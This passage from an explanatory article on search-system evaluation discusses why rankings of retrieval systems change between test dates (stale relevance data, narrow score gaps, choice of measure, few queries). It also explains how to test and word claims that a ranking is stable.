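All of these studies renewed the judgements, but Keller and colleagues found unstable rankings where the others found stable ones. Renewing the judgements therefore can't explain the difference, and it does not guarantee a stable ranking.

The size of the gaps between systems is a more convincing explanation. In *Still Fresh?*, six of the seven pairs that swapped on α-nDCG@10 had been within 1.5 points of each other in 2024. March scores in the web task ranged from 0.034 to 0.546, so most pairs were unlikely to swap. Keller and colleagues had only five systems, four of them respectable improvements on the fifth. The ranking of just the five best web systems would also look unstable from March to August.

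Much of the reversal among the web leaders, though, comes from systems that use past data. The baseline qrel-boost moves up pages that earlier users had found relevant to the same query. The RACOON team's run1 also used relevance information from preceding months. Both relied on data that ended in February, so it was fresh in March but six months old in August. The organisers put their losses between March and August at 30% and 32%, compared with 22% for rise, which expands queries with a language model and matches them to page titles and web addresses.

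This explanation fits the figures, but nobody tested it by refreshing the past data and running the systems again. If it is right, the August ranking describes systems that nobody had updated for half a year. A search company would update them every month or even every day, and run1 might then keep its lead. Anyone testing such systems should therefore report two results for the later date, one with the old data and one with updated data.

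The choice of measure also affects how rankings and scores change over time. When the same 14 models were compared on the same two snapshots, one pair swapped order on Recall@50 and 14 pairs did on Coverage@20. On TripClick, average scores rose over time on P@10 and nDCG but fell on bpref. Researchers should choose the main measure before looking at results from the second date, or they may report whichever one gives the steadiest ranking.

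Chance also causes swaps, especially when there are few questions. *NormasTCU* cites Voorhees's finding that about 50 queries are generally too few for stable results on P@10. Keller and colleagues used only the topics common to all rounds of TREC-COVID, at most 30. Even with 203 questions, the margin of error on the average gap between two models is about 2.8 points if the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. In most of the swaps on α-nDCG@10, the average gap was smaller than 2.8 points at both dates.

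A simple control can separate chance from the effect of the date. Researchers randomly split the questions from one date into two halves, rank the systems on each half and compute tau between the two rankings, repeating this many times. They then do the same with a random half of the questions from each of the two dates. If tau is about as low within one date as between the dates, the swaps are not evidence that the date matters. Earlier work by Gabriela González-Sáez, cited by Keller and colleagues, found that scores varied more between successive periods than between random parts of a collection. This suggests that time affects scores, but researchers still need to run the control for each ranking.

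### Wording the claim

If the ranking holds, the claim should name both dates and the measure. The LangChain results show that Qwen3 4B had the highest Recall@50 on the October 2024 documents and again on the October 2025 documents, but they don't show that it is the best retriever for technical questions or support a forecast for 2027. Any reported tau should include the number of systems and questions, since a tau of 0.9 means little for five systems.

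The score gaps between systems also belong in a claim that a ranking holds, because a system's lead can change a lot while the order stays the same, as happened in the SF-QA experiment. The gaps help readers judge whether systems with closer scores might have changed places, which was the doubt about EverydayBench's stable ranking.

If only the top of the ranking changes, evaluators can name the leading group and give its order at each date. For the web task, it would be fair to say that run1, qrel-boost and rise were the best three systems in August 2023, and that run1 had led them in March. The high tau is worth reporting as evidence about the field as a whole, but not as support for a single winner. A buyer can choose among the leaders on other grounds, such as the cost of supplying one of them with fresh data every month.

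If the ranking does not hold, the winner should be reported separately for each date. In the scientific task, OpenWebSearch's systems led on the queries from late 2024, and full-text BM25 led on those from January 2025. Averaging the two sets of results would put a third system, rm3-on-qrel-boost, first, even though it led on neither date.
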